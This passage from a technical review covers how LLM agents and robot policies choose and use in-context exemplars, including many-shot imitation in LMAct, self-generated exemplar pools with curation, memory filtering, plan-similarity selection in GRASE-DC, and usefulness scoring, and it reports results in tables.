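The result rules out the simplest explanations for most models, since these models could read the format, locate a matching step and produce a valid action. However, the control used one exemplar, so it doesn't show that a model can find the right step among hundreds. Ruoss and colleagues also point out that a model could succeed without understanding the observations, by counting the steps so far and copying the action with the same number.

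### Explanations and in-context interference

Ruoss and colleagues leave two main explanations open. Demonstrations alone may be a poor way to tell a model what to do, or models may struggle to use a long prompt in which every part matters. They also note that a different prompt or observation format might have given better scores, so their results are a lower bound on the models' performance.

LMAct calls the decline in performance with more exemplars "in-context interference". It appeared in the cheetah task and in the grid world with text drawings. Illegal actions don't seem to be the general cause, since most models kept choosing legal but worse actions. For o1-preview, however, the drop in the grid world closely followed a rise in illegal actions. When the grid world was given as coordinates, almost all of o1-preview's actions were illegal with two or more exemplars.

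The models' habit of repeating their last action may also have hurt their performance. Ruoss and colleagues removed past actions from the record of the current episode to prevent this, but performance usually got worse. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate in the grid world with coordinates fell from 27% to 7%.

The results across tasks fit the idea that models look up similar cases, as Bertsch and colleagues suggest for classification. Tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions, so 256 games are likely to contain the current one or something close to it. Chess positions rarely recur after the opening, and a cheetah state consists of 17 decimal numbers. In the grid world, a short rule (move towards the target) covers every case. Liu's experiments with competing text suggest that hundreds of nearly identical drawings or number lists could interfere with each other by competing for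 the model's attention, but LMAct tests neither this idea nor the lookup idea.

Retrieval might therefore help where random choice did not. Ruoss and colleagues deliberately left it out to measure what models can do when all the data is in the prompt.

### Tests with newer models

No known study has rerun the full sweep with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from the LEAPS benchmark, where many 2026 models learned patterns less well from very long prompts, but its tasks don't involve acting in an environment.

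Cost may be one obstacle. A chess game in LMAct lasts 38 steps on average. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, 100 games with 900,000 tokens of exemplars would cost about $8,900 for the exemplars alone, even with caching, and would test only one value of k.

Two robotics experiments from autumn 2026 tested in-context imitation with GPT-6 Astra, but only with zero or one exemplar. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model controlled a simulated two-armed robot by choosing target positions for its grippers. The tests covered 34 tasks with ten layouts each. The exemplar showed a correct solution to the same task in a different layout.

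| Exemplar | Success in 340 episodes | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | | |
| Images with gripper positions | 17.9% | 31 | 48 |
| Text description | 12.9% | 18 | 52 |

If an exemplar made no difference, changes in the two directions would be about equally common. The gap between them is about two standard errors for images and four for text, so the evidence of harm is much stronger for text. On the 15 tasks that the model never solved without an exemplar, it succeeded in two of 150 episodes with images and in none with text.

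The prompt already described each task and its scoring stages, so the exemplar could add less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may have copied positions that were correct only in the other layout, or that it may have struggled with precise movement rather than with understanding the task. They did not test either explanation.

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, varied how the agent saw its one exemplar. Their agent calls a separately trained program to grasp objects and keeps text notes from earlier attempts. On the longest tasks of a simulated benchmark, its success rates were:

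| Added to the text notes | Changed instructions | Objects in swapped positions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 72% |
| 16 still frames | 86% | 74% |
| The whole video | 84% | 66% |
| Still frames, an outline and short clips on request | 90% | 84% |

When the agent can request clips, it reads the still frames and a text outline before it starts. It then opens a clip of at most 20 frames when it needs to see a particular step, such as how the demonstrator grips a pot. On these tasks, it opened about ten clips per episode on average.

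Each column's results come from 50 episodes, or 100 for the first row, so the whole video was not clearly worse than no video. Averaged over both columns, the agent scored 87% with clips on request and 75% with the whole video, a difference of about two standard errors. The demonstration was the same in both cases, so the gain came from the outline and from seeing each part when it was needed.

Failed episodes averaged 21 clip views, compared with four in successful ones, because the agent kept rewatching a step that the robot could not carry out.

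## Self-generated exemplars: a growing pool with a fixed number shown

LMAct put as many as 512 expert episodes into one prompt. An agent can also keep thousands of episodes in a pool outside the prompt and read only a few at a time. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) tested this design on three benchmarks in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. They fixed the number of exemplars shown, k, at 6 or 10 and added the agent's own successful episodes to the pool, so the prompts stayed about the same length as the pool grew.

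### The loop

The agent works like ReAct but writes a plan first. Its prompts contain no instructions specific to a benchmark, so everything it learns about one comes from its exemplars. It handles each task as follows:

1. It retrieves k exemplars with similar goals and writes a plan.
2. It reads the first observation and retrieves k exemplars again, this time by goal, plan and observation.
3. It writes a thought.
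4. It retrieves k exemplars by goal, plan and that thought, and uses them to choose an action.
5. It reads the result and writes its next thought with the same exemplars still in the prompt. Then it returns to step 4.
6. If the benchmark's check reports success at the end, the agent adds the whole trajectory to the pool. Otherwise it stores nothing.

When a search uses several texts, the agent averages their cosine similarities. Suppose one stored trajectory scores 0.9 for the goal, 0.8 for the plan and 0.4 for the thought, which averages 0.70. Another scores 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, which averages 0.77, so it ranks higher even though its task is less similar. The agent prefers it because it contains a similar moment of decision. (These scores are invented.)

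A ten-step task involves twelve retrievals, or 72 exemplar slots at k = 6. In the ExpeL experiments and those of Ferraz and colleagues, changing exemplars during a task was mostly no better on ALFWorld than choosing them once. Every agent in Sarukkai and colleagues' main comparison retrieves at each step, so the differences between them come from the exemplar pool.

### Results with a growing pool

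Besides ALFWorld, the benchmarks were InterCode-SQL, where the agent queries a database to answer a user's question, and Wordcraft, a simplified version of the game Little Alchemy in which players combine elements to make new ones. The acting model was GPT-4o mini. The pool started with a few human-provided examples, and the baseline agent kept only those. All figures are averages of five runs.

| Benchmark | k | Examples at the start | Success with the starting pool | Success with the grown pool |
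|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 6 | 18 | 73% | 89% |
| InterCode-SQL | 6 | 10 | 75% | 79% |
| Wordcraft | 10 | 4 | 55% | 64% |

A bigger pool probably helps on ALFWorld because it contains more close matches. A pool of 18 examples covering six types of chore has an average of three per type, so about half of the six exemplars in a call would show a different type of chore from the current task.

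The Wordcraft result is harder to interpret because a pool of four trajectories cannot supply ten different ones. The number of distinct trajectories the agent saw probably rose along with the pool, so some of the nine-point gain may come from showing more exemplars.

### Diminishing returns

On all three benchmarks, most of the gain came within the first quarter of the training tasks. It came even sooner on ALFWorld, where the agent's success rate rose eleven points to 84% after 100 tasks, then only five more points over the next 3,400.

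Sarukkai and colleagues explain this by how often the agent retrieves each trajectory. If each call includes six exemplars, the average trajectory appears in 6% of calls with a pool of 100, but in only 0.2% with a pool of 3,000. Each new trajectory therefore influences fewer decisions than the ones before it, and it often replaces an exemplar that was almost as good.

They compare this pattern with the many-shot experiments of Bertsch and colleagues, but those experiments increased the number of exemplars in the prompt, while here that number stays fixed.

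Near-duplicates account for some of the waste. *Building Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Sarukkai and Zhang) describes a related agent that writes code for machine-learning libraries. It avoids storing near-identical solutions and gives priority to those that were hard to find.

### Compared with a stronger model or more attempts

With the 18 starting examples, GPT-4o solved 88% of the ALFWorld tasks. GPT-4o mini with the grown pool solved 89%, so growing the pool helped about as much as switching to the stronger model. On their conference poster, Sarukkai and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4o mini with a pool instead of GPT-4o would save more than $500,000 over a million tasks at the prices of the time.

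But the pool took thousands of practice tasks to build. AutoManual, an agent that writes itself an instruction manual from practice, reached 91% after 36 tasks. It used GPT-4 Turbo alongside GPT-4o mini, with observations and actions designed by hand for ALFWorld. With GPT-4o mini alone, it reached 72%.

Another way to raise success is to let the agent try each task several times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. The table compares several attempts using the starting pool with a single attempt using a larger pool. The "curated" pool comes from two methods for improving the pool's quality, described below.

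| Benchmark | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 4 attempts | 5 attempts | Grown pool, 1 attempt | Curated pool, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 73% | 87% | 92% | 94% | 96% | 89% | 93% |
| InterCode-SQL | 75% | 78% | 80% | 81% | 82% | 79% | 82% |
| Wordcraft | 55% | 62% | 64% | 66% | 72% | 64% | 69% |

The grown pool helped as much as giving the agent two to three attempts, and the curated pool as much as three to five. Making several attempts also requires a way to tell which one succeeded, whereas the pool needs such a check only while the agent is building it.

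The table also shows that the agent mostly failed on the same InterCode-SQL questions each time. If each attempt had failed at random a quarter of the time, two attempts would have solved 1 − 0.25² ≈ 94% of the tasks, but they solved 78%. That may be why the pool helped least there, since successes on other questions may not contain what is needed to solve the hard ones.

### Variation between pools

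Two runs over the same training tasks can produce pools of different quality. A trajectory stored early guides the agent on later tasks, and the agent stores those solutions too, so an early habit can spread through the pool. Success also fell at times within a run, so some added trajectories made the agent worse.

The ALFWorld result varied more when the pool was small, with a reported margin of ±4 points after 100 tasks and ±1 point after 3,500. Sarukkai and Zhang list how agents can avoid locking into narrow strategies as an open problem.

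### Copying the best pool

The first curation method uses this variation by selecting the better pools. Five copies of the agent work through the same tasks, each with its own pool. After 10 tasks, and each time the number of tasks doubles, the method compares the copies' recent success rates and replaces the worst pool with a copy of the best. This happens nine times over 3,500 tasks. The idea comes from population-based training, in which several models train in parallel and copies of the stronger ones replace the weaker ones.

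Sarukkai and colleagues copy whole pools because a pool can have qualities that no single trajectory has, such as covering many kinds of task. But replacing a pool also throws away its good trajectories.

### Scoring each trajectory

The second method scores individual trajectories by what happened when the agent used them. The score of a trajectory τ is

Q(τ) = Σ o_i · f_i(τ) / Σ f_i(τ)

where both sums run over the tasks for which the agent retrieved τ. The outcome o_i is 1 if the agent solved task i and 0 if it failed, and f_i(τ) is the number of times it retrieved τ during that task.

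In this invented example, the agent retrieved trajectories A and B for the same three tasks:

| New task | Outcome | Retrievals of A | Retrievals of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a clean tomato on the countertop | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Put a clean plate in the cabinet | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Put a clean apple in the fridge | 1 | 3 | 2 |

For A, Q = (1×6 + 0×1 + 1×3) / (6 + 1 + 3) = 9/10 = 0.9. For B, Q = (1×1 + 0×5 + 1×2) / (1 + 5 + 2) = 3/8 ≈ 0.38. Two of the three tasks succeeded for both A and B, but B scores lower because the agent relied on it mainly during the failed task.

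The method then builds a new pool by keeping only the highest-scoring successful trajectory for each training task from across all five pools.

The score measures association, so an exemplar can score well without helping. All six exemplars in a call share the same outcome, whichever of them helped, and a trajectory that the agent retrieves mainly for easy tasks will score well regardless of its quality. Comparing only trajectories of the same training task reduces the second problem, because the agent tends to retrieve them for similar new tasks. Measuring an exemplar's effect directly would require controlled trials of the same task with and without it.

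Sarukkai and colleagues checked the score by comparing the pool of highest-scoring trajectories with a pool built from the lowest-scoring trajectory for each task. The highest-scoring pool led to higher success at every pool size on ALFWorld and Wordcraft, but only at smaller sizes on InterCode-SQL. Every trajectory in both pools had solved its task, so success alone does not make a good exemplar. Some trajectories succeed despite bad decisions, which an agent that reads them may repeat.

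### Results with curation

| Pool | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting examples only | 73 ± 2% | 75 ± 1% | 55 ± 3% |
| Grown pool | 89 ± 1% | 79 ± 1% | 64 ± 3% |
| Copying the best pool | 91 ± 1% | 78 ± 1% | 64 ± 1% |
| Best trajectory for each task | 90 ± 2% | 81 ± 1% | 72 ± 2% |
| Both methods | 93 ± 3% | 82 ± 1% | 69 ± 1% |

These figures come from the latest version of the paper. An earlier version gave 91% as the best ALFWorld result. Some figures on the poster also differ by a percentage point, such as InterCode-SQL's rise from 74% to 78% before curation.

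Scoring trajectories helped most on Wordcraft, where it added eight points, nearly as much as growing the pool had. Copying the best pool helped only on ALFWorld. The gains there are small compared with the margins of error, so it is unclear which of the three curated pools is best.

Curation can also lower the success rate when the pool is small. After 100 ALFWorld tasks, the agent solved 84% without curation, 86% with either method alone and 81% with both. The success rates and scores that guide the selection are based on few tasks at that stage. Both methods also require five times as many model calls while the agent is collecting trajectories, but no extra calls when the agent is used.

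### Fine-tuning on the same trajectories

The pool can also serve as training data. Sarukkai and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the trajectories in the pool that had gone through both curation methods. The table shows the gain over the agent with the starting examples, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Curated pool in context | Fine-tuned on the curated pool |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 20 | 23 |
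| InterCode-SQL | 7 | 4 |
| Wordcraft | 14 | 19 |

Neither approach was better in every case. Fine-tuning looks better here than in Ferraz and colleagues' experiments, but those deliberately held some types of chore out of training, and the fine-tuned models did poorly on them.

The records also help predict failure. For InterCode-SQL and Wordcraft, a classifier trained on the records estimated from a task's goal and first observation whether the agent would solve it. With the largest pools, it ranked a solved task above a failed one 77% of the time on InterCode-SQL and 71% on Wordcraft. A developer could use such estimates to send the hardest tasks to a stronger model.

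### What happens when the pool includes failures

Sarukkai and colleagues store only successes, partly because a failed trajectory doesn't show which step caused the failure. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how much this filter matters. They tested three agents, also based on GPT-4o mini, that each retrieve a fixed number of past records however large the pool becomes. The first writes code to answer questions about health records (four records retrieved), the second predicts a car's path (one), and the third identifies attacks on networked devices (three).

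| What the agent adds to its pool | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that an LLM judge accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that match the known answer closely enough | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

On the health records, storing every attempt produced a pool of 2,411 records, while the strictest filter kept 1,012 and tripled the success rate. The more closely a retrieved record's task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the record's, including its mistakes. If the agent then stores its own faulty output, the mistake can spread to later tasks.

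The LLM judge did worse than a fixed pool on driving, so the method depends on a reliable check.

Xiong and colleagues also tested a deletion rule closely resembling the Q score. It removes a record once the agent has retrieved it a minimum number of times and the average outcome of those tasks is too low. With the strict filter, the rule raised success from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. With the LLM judge, it lowered success on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%.

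Deleting records that the agent rarely retrieved cut the strictly filtered health-record pool from 1,012 to 302 without lowering success, so most of the pool had been contributing very little.

Failures can still be useful in other forms. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) compares memories built from successes, failures or both, on questions that may have no answer. When the memories were shortened trajectories, successes alone worked best with both models tested. When they were general principles written from the trajectories, failures alone worked best with one model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

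In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), agents that choose among many tools covered more of what a request needed when their memory included failures as well as successes, but a memory of successes alone was more efficient. In one example, either kind of memory raised the share of the right tools that the agent selected from 20% to 80%, but the agent needed ten turns with the mixed memory and five with successes alone.

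*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) points out that a single success or failure label for a whole trajectory does not show which actions mattered, so a lesson drawn from it may be wrong. Its system therefore links each lesson to the trajectory it came from, so the agent can check the original record.

### A newer model and a capped pool

*Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) tested a growing pool on ALFWorld with gpt-5-mini. The agent always saw one fixed exemplar and could retrieve up to five summaries of its own earlier attempts, including failed ones. Averaged over two runs, it solved 86% of 100 tasks without retrieval and 97.5% with an unlimited pool.

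A pool capped at 50 records did about as well as an unlimited one. The best capped pool also solved 97.5%, and deleting the oldest record whenever the pool was full gave 96%. In a longer run of 200 tasks, the agent solved 182 without retrieval, 192 with an unlimited pool and 190 to 192 with a capped one. GPT-4o mini gained five points between 100 and 3,500 training tasks, but an agent that solves more than 95% after 100 tasks has little room to improve with a larger pool.

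On 50 new tasks, the agent retrieving from an unlimited pool also needed fewer steps than the agent without retrieval, averaging 10.8 instead of 21.0, and solved 47 tasks instead of 39.

Reddy then added three fake failed attempts to the pool for every real one. The fakes had the same task descriptions as the real ones, so similarity retrieval could not separate them. The share of retrieved records that were both successful and relevant fell from 20.2% to 12.4% with the unlimited pool, and from 15.8% to 3.8% with the pool that deleted its oldest records. With a pool that scored records partly by whether they were successful, the share stayed at about 17%.

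The success rate changed much less. The agent solved 95 of 100 tasks with the unlimited pool, 94 with the pool that deleted its oldest records and 97 with the scored pool, compared with 88 without retrieval. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences among the three pools could be due to chance.

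## Selecting exemplars by task description, by plan and by measured usefulness

Selecting by task description could not separate Reddy's fake records from the real ones. An agent can also choose exemplars by the plan used to solve them, or by how much they have raised success in the past. If either method finds better exemplars, the agent may need fewer of them to perform as well.

### Early evidence for similarity

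Xu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models*, tested models on a house-search tool with 15 functions. The model reads a request, such as one for a four-bedroom house for sale in Palo Alto, and writes a series of function calls that set the location, choose between buying and renting, set the other criteria and start the search.

The pool held ten hand-written examples. None used the same combination of functions as any of the 100 test requests, and three of the functions did not appear in any example. For each request, the prompt included the three examples with the most similar requests.

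| Model | Success with no exemplars | Success with three retrieved exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.6% | 97.0% |
| StarCoder | 7.0% | 82.0% |
| LLaMA 30B | 0% | 66.0% |
| CodeGen 16B | 0% | 52.0% |

Ten examples were therefore enough for these models to handle new combinations of calls. But Xu and colleagues did not test random examples. Every valid search starts with the location and the choice between buying and renting, and ends with the search call. Any three examples would have shown that order, so some of the gain may not have come from choosing similar examples.

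*BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024) compared retrieved exemplars with random ones. Its agent used Google's PaLM 2 and built its own pool of exemplars without human demonstrations. The agent explored an environment, wrote an instruction to fit what it had done, and tried to follow that instruction. It repeated this until a check with a separate prompt found that the instruction and the trajectory matched. For each new task, the agent retrieved the three demonstrations with the most similar instructions.

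The comparison used ToolQA, a set of questions that require tools such as databases and calculators:

| Exemplars | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.9 |
| Random | 38.0 |
| Retrieved, with their instructions shuffled | 41.4 |
| Retrieved | 42.2 |

In the shuffled condition, the agent saw the retrieved trajectories paired with the wrong instructions. It scored half a point higher than with no exemplars, which Murty and colleagues attribute to seeing valid action sequences. Correct pairing added another 0.8 points. However, random exemplars also show valid action sequences, and they lowered the score by 2.9 points. Format alone therefore did not help on ToolQA, and the main benefit of retrieval was avoiding irrelevant exemplars. These differences are all small.

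The gain was larger on ten hard MiniWoB++ tasks, where retrieved demonstrations raised the average score from 46.8 to 61.0. Murty and colleagues did not run the random or shuffled comparison on these tasks. Removing demonstrations that did not carry out their instructions raised the score by another seven points, so correctness mattered as well as relevance.

### Similar wording, different plans

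Two tasks can have nearly the same description but need very different solutions. Zhao, Sedghi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Planning with Action Sequence Similarity*, give the example of a pile of 100 blocks. "Put b1 on the table" and "put b100 on the table" differ by one word. If b1 is at the top and b100 is just above the bottom block, the first requires moving one block and the second 99.

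Their method, GRASE-DC, came out of Google DeepMind and compares plans instead of descriptions. It reduces each plan to the names of its actions, in order, and ignores which objects they apply to. The similarity of two plans A and B is

Sim(A, B) = |LCAS(A, B)|² / (|A| × |B|)

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of actions in the plans, and LCAS is the longest unbroken run of actions that appears in both. The formula multiplies the share of A that the run covers by the share of B that it covers.

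Suppose plan A swaps two stacked blocks and plan B builds a tower of four from two stacks of two:

- A: unstack, put down, pick up, stack
- B: unstack, put down, pick up, stack, pick up, stack

The longest common run is all four actions of A, so the similarity is 4² / (4 × 6) = 16/24 ≈ 0.67.

Zhao, Sedghi and colleagues also show a case where the choice of exemplar decided the outcome. The test problem has six blocks, five of them in one tower, and its reference solution takes ten actions. The stored problem with the most similar description also has six blocks, but its solution has eight actions and shares a run of six with the reference solution. Its plan similarity is therefore 36/80 = 0.45. Another stored problem has five blocks, but its solution is the same ten actions in the same order, so its plan similarity is 1.

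With the first exemplar, Gemini 1.5 Pro tried to put a block on top of one that still had two others stacked on it. With the second, it solved the problem.

### Choosing exemplars before the plan exists

The agent does not know the correct plan for a new task, so GRASE-DC uses a draft:

1. The model writes a draft plan with random exemplars in its prompt, typically ten.
2. The method ranks the pool by the similarity between each stored plan and the draft.
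3. It discards every stored problem whose similarity is less than one standard deviation above the pool's average.
4. It keeps all problems more than three standard deviations above the average.
5. It groups the remaining problems into clusters with similar plans and takes at most two from each cluster.
6. The model solves the task again with the chosen exemplars.

GRASE consists of the first two steps alone, and an agent can use it with any fixed k. The clustering steps remove near-duplicates, as Set-BSR does for task descriptions, and let the number of exemplars vary from task to task.

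### Accuracy with fewer exemplars

Zhao, Sedghi and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on 300 problems per task. The model wrote each plan in one go, without acting in an environment. A program then checked whether every action was possible and whether the plan reached the goal. On the block-stacking task, accuracy in percent was:

| Exemplars chosen by | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 40 | k = 100 |
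|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 36 | 39 | 43 | 37 | 37 | 35 |
| Task description (shared words) | 25 | 36 | 40 | 39 | 41 | 36 |
| Draft plan | 50.7 | 58 | 54.7 | 53 | 49.3 | 49 |
| Reference solution | 43 | 57 | 61 | 64 | 67 | 66 |

A single exemplar chosen by draft plan did better than any number of randomly chosen exemplars up to 100. Choosing by task description was no better than choosing at random, and an embedding model did not help either. With ten exemplars, it scored 41%.

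Accuracy fell after four exemplars when they were selected using draft plans, but kept rising up to 40 when they were selected using the reference solution, which a real agent would not have. Zhao, Sedghi and colleagues suggest that errors in the drafts reduce the benefit of additional exemplars. With only one exemplar, however, selecting by the draft gave higher accuracy than selecting by the reference solution. They suggest that the draft shows which of several possible solutions the model is likely to use, so the exemplar helps it avoid small mistakes in that solution.

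Clustering raised accuracy to 59.3% with an average of 12.2 exemplars. The next table gives each method's best result on this task and four others, with k in brackets. In Minigrid, the model plans a route through rooms with locked doors. In Logistics, it delivers packages by truck and plane. In Tetris, it slides pieces on a grid, and in trip planning, it orders visits to cities linked by direct flights.

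| Task | Random | Task description | Draft plan | Draft plan with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 43% (10) | 41% (40) | 58% (4) | 59.3% (12.2) |
| Minigrid | 58% (100) | 49% (100) | 64.3% (100) | 62.7% (15.7) |
| Tetris | 5.7% (40) | 7% (20) | 16% (100) | 43.7% (17.4) |
| Logistics | 20.7% (40) | 38.7% (20) | 26% (4) | 37% (16.1) |
| Trip planning | 39.7% (20) | 38% (20) | 51.3% (100) | not reported |

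On every task, ten or fewer exemplars chosen by draft plan did at least as well as the best-performing number of randomly chosen ones. Zhao, Sedghi and colleagues report in their abstract that GRASE-DC needs 27.3% fewer exemplars on average than random selection, but they do not show how they calculated this figure.

Counting only the exemplars in the final prompt also leaves out the ones used for the draft. The final prompt that scored 50.7% on block stacking had a single exemplar, but the draft before it used about ten random ones. A model that answers once therefore saves little or nothing overall. An agent that rereads its exemplars at every step could save much more, because it would need the draft only once.

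Choosing exemplars by task description can be enough when similar descriptions imply similar plans. In Logistics, it scored nearly as well as choosing by the reference solution, which reached 40%. Each kind of object there allows only a few actions, and a plane can only fly between airports, so problems with similar objects have similar plans. In ALFWorld, words such as "clean" and "hot" largely determine the steps, which may be why retrieval by description worked so well there for ExpeL.

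Selecting exemplars by draft plan also helped when the test problems were harder than any in the pool. Problems in the pool had 3 to 7 blocks, and the test problems had 8 to 20. The best result with random selection was 16%, while selection by draft plan with clustering reached 40.7% with an average of 13.9 exemplars.

A program that checks plans can raise accuracy further by letting the model retry only the problems it got wrong. Accuracy on block stacking reached 80% with clustering, a second round and such a checker. Some of that comes from the retries, since random exemplars with the same checker and a second round reached 59%.

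These results depend on the model. Draft plans generally helped GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B as well, but no model below 70 billion parameters solved more than 3% of the block-stacking problems. The method also assumes that a model can write a useful plan before it acts. An agent looking for a lettuce, for example, does not know in advance how many cabinets it will have to open. Gupta and colleagues suspected that early planning held back their subtask agent on AppWorld. Zhao, Sedghi and colleagues leave ALFWorld and web tasks to future work.

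### Scoring demonstrations by their effect on success

A more direct method is to try different exemplars and see which ones raise success. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Similar Is Not Useful*, though with a robot policy rather than an LLM agent. The policy is a 2.9-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. At each step, it retrieves the four frames from its pool of demonstrations that look most like the current camera image, along with the action taken in each. It always sees four frames, so the experiment changed only the pool they came from.

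The tests used LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, with 20 demonstrations per task. For each task, Li, Zhao and colleagues drew 60 random pools of five demonstrations and ran the policy ten times with each pool. Every demonstration appeared in about 15 of the 60 pools. They then calculated a usefulness score for each one with ridge regression:

φ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X has a row for each pool and a column for each demonstration, with a 1 where the pool contains the demonstration and a 0 otherwise. The vector y holds the pools' success rates. X and y are both centred by subtracting their averages. The constant λ, set to 1, keeps scores from becoming large when there is little evidence. A demonstration gets a high score if pools that contain it succeed more often than pools that do not.

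This score is computed from random pools of demonstrations, whereas Sarukkai and colleagues' quality score uses the demonstrations the agent retrieved. A demonstration therefore cannot get a high score just because the agent used it on easy tasks.

They then compared four ways of choosing five demonstrations, using 40 new starting positions per task. The similar pool contained the five demonstrations with a frame closest to the first camera image. Success rates were:

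| Pool of five | 7 original tasks | 12 further tasks | All 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest usefulness scores | 77.5% | 60.0% | 66.4% |
| Most similar | 65.7% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Random | 67.5% | 48.5% | 55.5% |
| Lowest usefulness scores | 54.6% | 37.5% | 43.8% |

The most useful demonstrations beat the most similar by 10.8 points (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 16.2), and the most similar did no better than random demonstrations. Across the random pools of the original seven tasks, the correlation between similarity to the test scenes and success averaged only 0.10.

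The scores for individual demonstrations were unreliable. When Li, Zhao and colleagues calculated them separately from two halves of the trial runs, the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.14. Their evidence for the method is the 22.6-point gap between the best and worst pools, which they measured on starting positions they had not used for scoring.

The most useful demonstrations beat the most similar by 12.9 points with pools of three and 11.8 with five, but by only 0.7 with ten. There were only 20 demonstrations to choose from, so a pool of ten includes half of them and the choice matters less. The best five also beat the full pool of 20 by 7 points, which is the clearest sign here that a few good demonstrations can work better than a larger collection.

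### The narrow range where selection matters

Li, Zhao and colleagues first checked that the policy used its demonstrations by replacing each task's pool with another task's demonstrations. Success fell from 87.9% to 1.7% on 12 tasks from the policy's training, and from 26.2% to 0.6% on eight other tasks. The weak result for similarity therefore did not come from a policy that ignored its demonstrations. Three other published versions of the policy failed this check, so the main experiment covers only one version.

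Many tasks left no room for selection to help. Li, Zhao and colleagues included only tasks that the policy solved between 25% and 85% of the time with the full pool. Of the 73 tasks they screened for the second group, 12 qualified, 57 were too hard and four were too easy. The 10.8-point gain therefore applies to about a sixth of the screened tasks, and the average gain over all 73 would probably be much smaller.

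*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) shows that a demonstration can help much more on one task than on another. GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly, with and without one annotated demonstration. It placed a picture frame correctly in 1 of 20 attempts without the demonstration and in 13 of 20 with it. On a gear-installation task, it succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts either way. With the demonstration, it brought the gear to the right place but usually failed to install it.

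### The case for similarity

Similarity retrieval takes much less compute than either alternative. Scoring exemplars for one robot task took 600 trial runs, or about 8.4 hours on a GPU. A simpler method, which tries ten random pools ten times each and keeps the best, achieved about two thirds of the gain with 100 runs.

Trial runs would cost far more for an LLM agent. In the earlier 50-step example, the instructions and the agent's own record cost about $3 in input tokens per run with GPT-6 Astra. At that price, 100 runs would cost $300 and 600 runs $1,800 for each type of task, not counting exemplars and output. Trial runs also require an environment that can be reset and a reliable check of success. GRASE-DC avoids trial runs but requires a known solution for every problem in the pool, and its pools held 1,300 to 82,000 problems. Similarity retrieval by description needs neither trial runs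 nor known solutions. Murty and colleagues' pool, for example, had no human demonstrations and no external check of success.

Similarity also had little room to help in the robot experiment, because every pool already contained only demonstrations of the right task. The policy still chose its four frames by similarity within each pool, so the experiment tested only whether also choosing the pool by similarity helps.

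Li, Zhao and colleagues also pooled demonstrations from pairs of tasks. When the two tasks had different scenes, the five most similar demonstrations all came from the right task in every test. When the tasks shared a scene and differed only in their goal, only about half came from the right task, no better than chance. An agent whose pool covers many types of task needs to separate them in this way. *AgentSM* (2026), for example, describes an agent that answers questions by querying databases. The agent first filters its stored trajectories, then picks the one whose question is most similar to the new one.

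Developers can also select exemplars by comparing transferable knowledge, which is more informative than task descriptions. In *DICE* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a small language model extracted this knowledge from each stored trajectory and from the agent's current situation. At every step, the agent received the trajectories whose knowledge was most similar to that extracted from its situation. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on ALFWorld, this raised a ReAct agent's success rate from 57.5% to 67.9%. The method requires no training, but it still relies on a check of success because the pool contained only successful runs.

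### Combining similarity with usefulness

An agent can also learn which exemplars are useful while it works on ordinary tasks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, use similarity to make a shortlist and then rank the shortlisted records by

score = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × Q

after putting both quantities on the same scale. Here λ sets the balance between the two, and Q is a running estimate of how well tasks go when the agent uses the record. After each task, the agent updates the estimate for every record it used:

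Q_new = Q_old + α × (r − Q_old)

where r is the result of the task and α sets how fast the estimate changes. If Q is 0.5, α is 0.2 and the task succeeds (r = 1), Q rises to 0.6. If the task fails (r = 0), Q falls to 0.4. (These numbers are invented.) Like Sarukkai and colleagues' score, Q gives every record in the prompt the same credit, whichever one helped.

With repeated attempts at the same tasks, MemRL solved more of them at least once than the strongest competing memory method, by 3.8 percentage points on average across the benchmarks and by 6.2 points on ALFWorld. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues froze the records and tested the agent on new tasks, the gain was 2.8 points on average and 5.8 points on ALFWorld.

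Better selection can help only if the agent does not already find a suitable exemplar. *Beyond Retrieval* (Li, Wang and colleagues) reports that a reusable trajectory was available for 94.8% of tasks after ranking. Rewriting the same trajectory for the new task raised success to 62.3% and used 48.9% fewer tokens than showing it in full.

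## Short distilled records: how many to retrieve

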